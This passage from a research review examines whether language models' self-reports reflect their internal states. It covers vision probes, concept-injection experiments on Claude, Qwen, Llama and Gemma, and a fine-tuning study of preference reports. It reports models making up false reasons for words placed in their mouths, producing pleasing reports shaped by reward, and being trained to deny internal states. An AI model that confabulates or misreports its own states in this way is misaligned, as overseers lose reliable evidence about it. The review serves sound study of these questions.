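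Other studies suggest that language models can improve the visual information they receive from encoders, as well as fail to use it. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found that in 33.3 per cent of questions about artistic style, the correct information was present inside the language model but missing from its answer. But the language model had also improved some of the information. Its best activations scored 46.1 on matching parts of objects, compared with 36.9 for the activations it received. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, report that the language model could largely compensate when they weakened the visual activations.

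In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) tried to make models use more of what they encode by highlighting the parts of an image that the models' deeper layers already attended to. This raised accuracy in four model families without any training. This gain is better evidence of unused information than a probe alone, because the model itself has to produce the answer.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tried to predict the answers to spatial tasks from the activations of 14 vision encoders, and some results were close to those of probes trained on shuffled answers. The probes used activations averaged over the whole image, which could erase details of where things are, so the paper warns that a poor result doesn't mean the information is absent.

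### Known answers, single steps and single tasks

Both the taxi study and the line-break study depended on knowing the right answer at every moment. To find the code for an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues needed thousands of examples in which they knew the taxi was there. Nobody could collect such examples for a diamond that has disappeared in an attack no one understands. The taxi's world is also unusually simple. Its streets never change, each move has exactly one result, and the input lists every move without error. A system that describes photographs has to cope with blur, hidden objects and things it has never encountered.

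A successful edit may also be weak evidence of what happens several steps later. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict the next frames of a simulated environment and use each prediction as input for the next. In one game, replacing a network's activations with those it would have had after receiving the real frame raised its accuracy about the terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, most of the benefit had faded, with accuracy at 70.0 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent without the edit. The test that moved the taxi to a new intersection checked only the next turn, and the repair worked on whole rides only because the researchers repeated it after every move.

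Even the account of the line-break mechanism is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, allows for uncertainty in its count, or handles words made of several tokens. Using the geometry from the last step to predict line breaks in real text gave an AUROC of 0.91, so the simple rule leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. The study also covers only one small skill, so it provides no evidence about whether the same model tracks the location of a city or the contents of an image.

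Extending such work to many skills would take a lot of work. The researchers first tried to understand line breaking with probes and edits alone, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The features gave them better clues, but dozens seemed related to line breaks, and the researchers had to run tests on specially prepared text to tell them apart. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar features in openly available models, and found that automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting.

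## Whether a model's reports about itself come from its internal states

A model that tells a doctor it used an X-ray may have guessed, so asking it is not a reliable substitute for tracing the mechanism, even though tracing takes a lot of work. The gaming problem also applies to what a model says about itself. Human writing is full of descriptions of seeing, feeling and thinking, and a model can reproduce them without any matching internal state, just as vision-language models describe images that nobody sent.

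Experimenters can test a model's report about its activations by changing the activations themselves, rather than waiting for a change as they would have to when testing a report about the weather.

### Reports that anyone could make

A self-report can be accurate without coming from the state it describes. For example, a chatbot's statement that it is a language model is accurate, but it comes from training rather than from any examination of its own structure.

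In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a language model, after writing a sentence, could correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts later tests in which a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and one that had written a "factual" sentence a low one, whatever the real setting was. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

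Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in a test that seems harder for a model to pass without using its internal states. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh et al. gave the task to a simple classifier that received only the vectors for the words, before any of the model's layers had processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model. When they sorted the sentences along an arbitrary direction unrelated to their meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common group.

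These tests do not show privileged access, where a model's report depends on its internal states in a way that an outsider could not work out from the text.

### Putting a thought into a model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection, using concepts such as "bread".

1. Ask the model to tell you about bread, and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
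2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is a vector for bread.
3. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and will do so in some trials but not in others.
4. Add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations, and ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

The prompt never mentions bread, so the model can't get the answer from it. But the injection might make the model start talking about bread, and it could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming it, named it correctly and wrote coherently. With 50 words and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. The commercially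 released models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so by the rule of three their rate of false reports is probably below 3 per cent.

Failures were more common than successes. One response to the injected vector for "ocean" was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To test whether injections make the model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. A second test examined whether the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it mention the injected concept, such as bread. The prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

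Not every model passes these controls. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Injection made it more likely to answer "yes", even to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" This general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect.

In one experiment, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, without mentioning injected thoughts, but wrote the answer for it, for example "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he added the vector for bread to the activations for the sentence, before the answer, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Adding the vector after the answer did not have this effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depends partly on its earlier activations,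 even though the claim is false in these trials.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of trials with coherent responses, and Llama in 4.3 to 31.7 per cent. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9 per cent of the time for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

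When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models could partly read the injected concept, we would expect many of their mistakes to be close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Adding a vector for a concept makes a model more likely to talk about that concept, which is a simpler explanation for the correct names. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection before the model began its answer. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injections were in the later layers. Wrong guesses also appeared earlier in the response, after about 12 words, compared with 15 to 43 words for correct ones, depending on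 the layer. So detecting an injection and naming the concept seem to be largely separate processes.

Some of their controls make the detection rates look less impressive. At many layers, Qwen reported injected thoughts in another model as often as in itself. Even at one of the best layers and a high injection strength, it reported feeling as if it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent. It reported its own injections more often than either of these at the same layer, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the result.

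### A detector of large activations

Singh and colleagues point out that a very simple rule could produce accurate reports. If injections make activations unusually large, and large activations make the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely, the reports would be right, even though the rule needs no representation of a thought. They compare the rule to a metal strip that bends with temperature. Calling the strip a representation explains little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature.

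They propose testing this rule with large activations that nobody has edited, and with edits that don't make the activations large. The size, or norm, of a set of activations is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if a layer has two activations, 3 and 4, their size is √(9 + 16) = 5, so a detector that responds only to sizes above 8 would not respond.

| Edit | Activations afterwards | Size | Detector responds |
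| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | no |
| Add (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 10 | yes |
| Add (0, −8) | (3, −4) | 5 | no |

The detector misses the last edit, although it is the larger of the two. A model that still reported such edits could not be relying on their size alone. Singh and colleagues would also look for a state that responds to several kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence.

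There is already evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 reported no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models had to say where the injection was, and only the first word of each answer counted, so they couldn't use clues from what they had already written. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, three models from different companies chose the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. With random vectors of the same size, they did worse than chance. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so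 the rates would be lower for ordinary concepts. These controls match the size of the edit but not the size of the activations it produces, so the proposed tests would still be worth doing.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of the process in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in its later layers, which they call gates, are most active when nothing is unusual, and push the model to answer "no". Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond to changes in a particular direction, and together they switch the gates off. Resetting the gates to their values from a run without an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into one without made the model report a thought that wasn't there up to 25.1 per cent of the time.

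Detection is more complicated than a threshold on size. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the reverse. The model reported both injections for 23.3 per cent of the pairs. This suggests that detection isn't just a push towards "yes" along one direction, because reversing such a push should make "yes" less likely.

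The mechanism may still detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without editing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had rarely reported injections in ordinary trials, often reported them in these. When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

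By the separation test, these models have a state that tracks something like "this is unusual" rather than "someone has edited my activations". Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a kind of introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal path and doesn't simply put the change into words. They have a point, since a person can notice a strange mood without knowing whether bad news or a drug caused it. But a model that can't distinguish an edit from an odd prompt can't tell people which one happened.

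### When a report and a choice share a mechanism

Injected thoughts are artificial. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports about something a model had learned to do, which was to make choices for fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines. Each machine has five attributes, such as noise and price, and Gregor gives each one a hidden weight between −100 and 100. The machine's score is

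U = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where pᵢ is his weight for an attribute, xᵢ is the machine's value for it, and the fraction shows where that value falls between the lowest and highest possible. To take just two attributes, suppose Gregor's weights are −100 for noise and 40 for capacity. A machine at 20 per cent of the range for noise and 50 per cent for capacity scores −20 + 20 = 0. One at 60 and 90 per cent scores −60 + 36 = −24, so he chooses the quieter machine.

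The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters without showing it the weights behind those choices. They then asked it, in separate conversations, to choose between machines and to state the weights it was using. The weights were random, so the model could not work them out from common sense, and the separate conversations kept it from reading its earlier choices.

The model learned to make good choices before it learned to report accurately the weights behind them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

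An accurate report could still come from a separate store of facts about Gregor. To test whether the reports and choices had a common source, Atkinson and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights for each new character, on top of the 1,000-step and 3,000-step models. They estimated how much each part of these weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means that the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. To check causation, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the effect.

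This test does not require anyone to read the report, so it might one day help with reports that nobody can check. For now, it can distinguish groups of models but cannot reliably classify individual ones. The similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate reporters and 0.10 among the others. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.2 would exclude about 30 per cent of the accurate reporters and admit about 12 per cent of the others. Some accurate reporters with low scores may be what the researchers call correct confabulators, models that reach the right answer through a process unconnected with their choices.

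The comparison also covers only one family of models and only preferences that fit a simple formula. All the models that reported accurately were built on the 3,000-step model and all the others on the 1,000-step one, so the 32 pairs are less independent than they look. Other changes between those two stages of training may account for some of the difference in similarity.

### Weighing a report by its cause

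These experiments suggest that finding out what caused a self-report can show how much evidence it provides. If training on human writing, or a reward for pleasing answers, would produce "I can see a fracture" whatever the internal state, the report's likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the report disappears when researchers remove the state, and returns when they restore it, the ratio is higher. People have proposed this test mainly for claims about consciousness, but it applies equally to reports about ordinary internal states.

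A model's denials need the same scrutiny. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Their silence is no evidence that they feel nothing. Chatbots may have had similar training, since developers often teach them to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the feature direction that Gemma 3 uses to refuse requests. At a fairly low injection strength, the share of injections the model detected rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the rate at which it reported an injection when there was none rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Before the change, a denial was about 0.9 times as likely with an injection as without one, so it was very weak evidence that there had been no injection. Afterwards, a denial was about 0.4 times as likely with an injection as without one, and a "yes" was nearly 9 times as likely.

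Researchers can calculate these ratios because they know when they injected a thought. But if a model says it is unsure about an X-ray, someone first has to find the internal state that corresponds to being unsure, and a probe for that state could be wrong for the same reasons as any other probe. An edit may also cause an accurate report without working through the state in question, which is called causal bypassing. For example, a vector for bread can directly make a model say "bread". It doesn't directly make the model say that someone has injected a thought, so detecting an injection is better evidence than naming the injected thought.

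### Monitoring and introspection

Some philosophers would not call any of this introspection. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, criticises "lightweight" accounts, on which a system introspects if it represents its own internal states and can use those representations to guide its behaviour. She objects that many systems monitor and regulate themselves although nobody thinks they introspect. She also argues that introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject who persists through it, whereas only a written record connects one step of a chatbot's conversation to the next.

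Her other argument is about mistaking another's state for one's own. Someone who feels hungry may misidentify the feeling, but can't sensibly wonder whether somebody else is feeling it. A model that estimates its temperature from a sentence could make this mistake, because another model might have written the sentence.

Concept injection avoids part of this objection, since the evidence is inside the model and not in a text that anyone can read. But at many layers, an injection into Qwen made it as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself, which looks a lot like the error Zakharova describes. Her argument about a persisting subject is harder to test, but tracking doesn't require such a subject, since even a thermostat tracks temperature.

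### What a true self-report says about the outside world

Concept injection, like other edits, can't show where a state normally comes from, so even a true self-report may carry no information about the outside world. If the caller who recites the seasonal average says "I have the number 24 in mind", he is right, but his listeners learn nothing about this afternoon's weather.

Suppose a researcher shows a vision-language model an X-ray of a healthy wrist and adds a vector for "fracture" to its activations. If the model reports that it is thinking about a fracture, it is right about its internal state, but the same state could also cause it to report falsely that the wrist is fractured. A mirage could arise in the same way without a researcher's intervention if the question alone produced that state.

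Reports of where a state came from would be more useful. In the closest experiment so far, Lindsey gave models a sentence to read while injecting an unrelated word, and asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models succeeded at both tasks far more often than chance, so the injection had not replaced what they read. But Lindsey asked for only one of the two at a time, and the models never had to say which had come from the text. When Singh and colleagues asked about the source directly, the models they tested failed.

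A tester could ask a vision-language model whether its answer came from the image or from what such images usually show, and sometimes remove the image or swap it for a surprising one. If the model reported the source correctly, because of the states that carry information from the image, its reports could show a doctor when it had not used an X-ray, though it could still misread the X-rays it did use.
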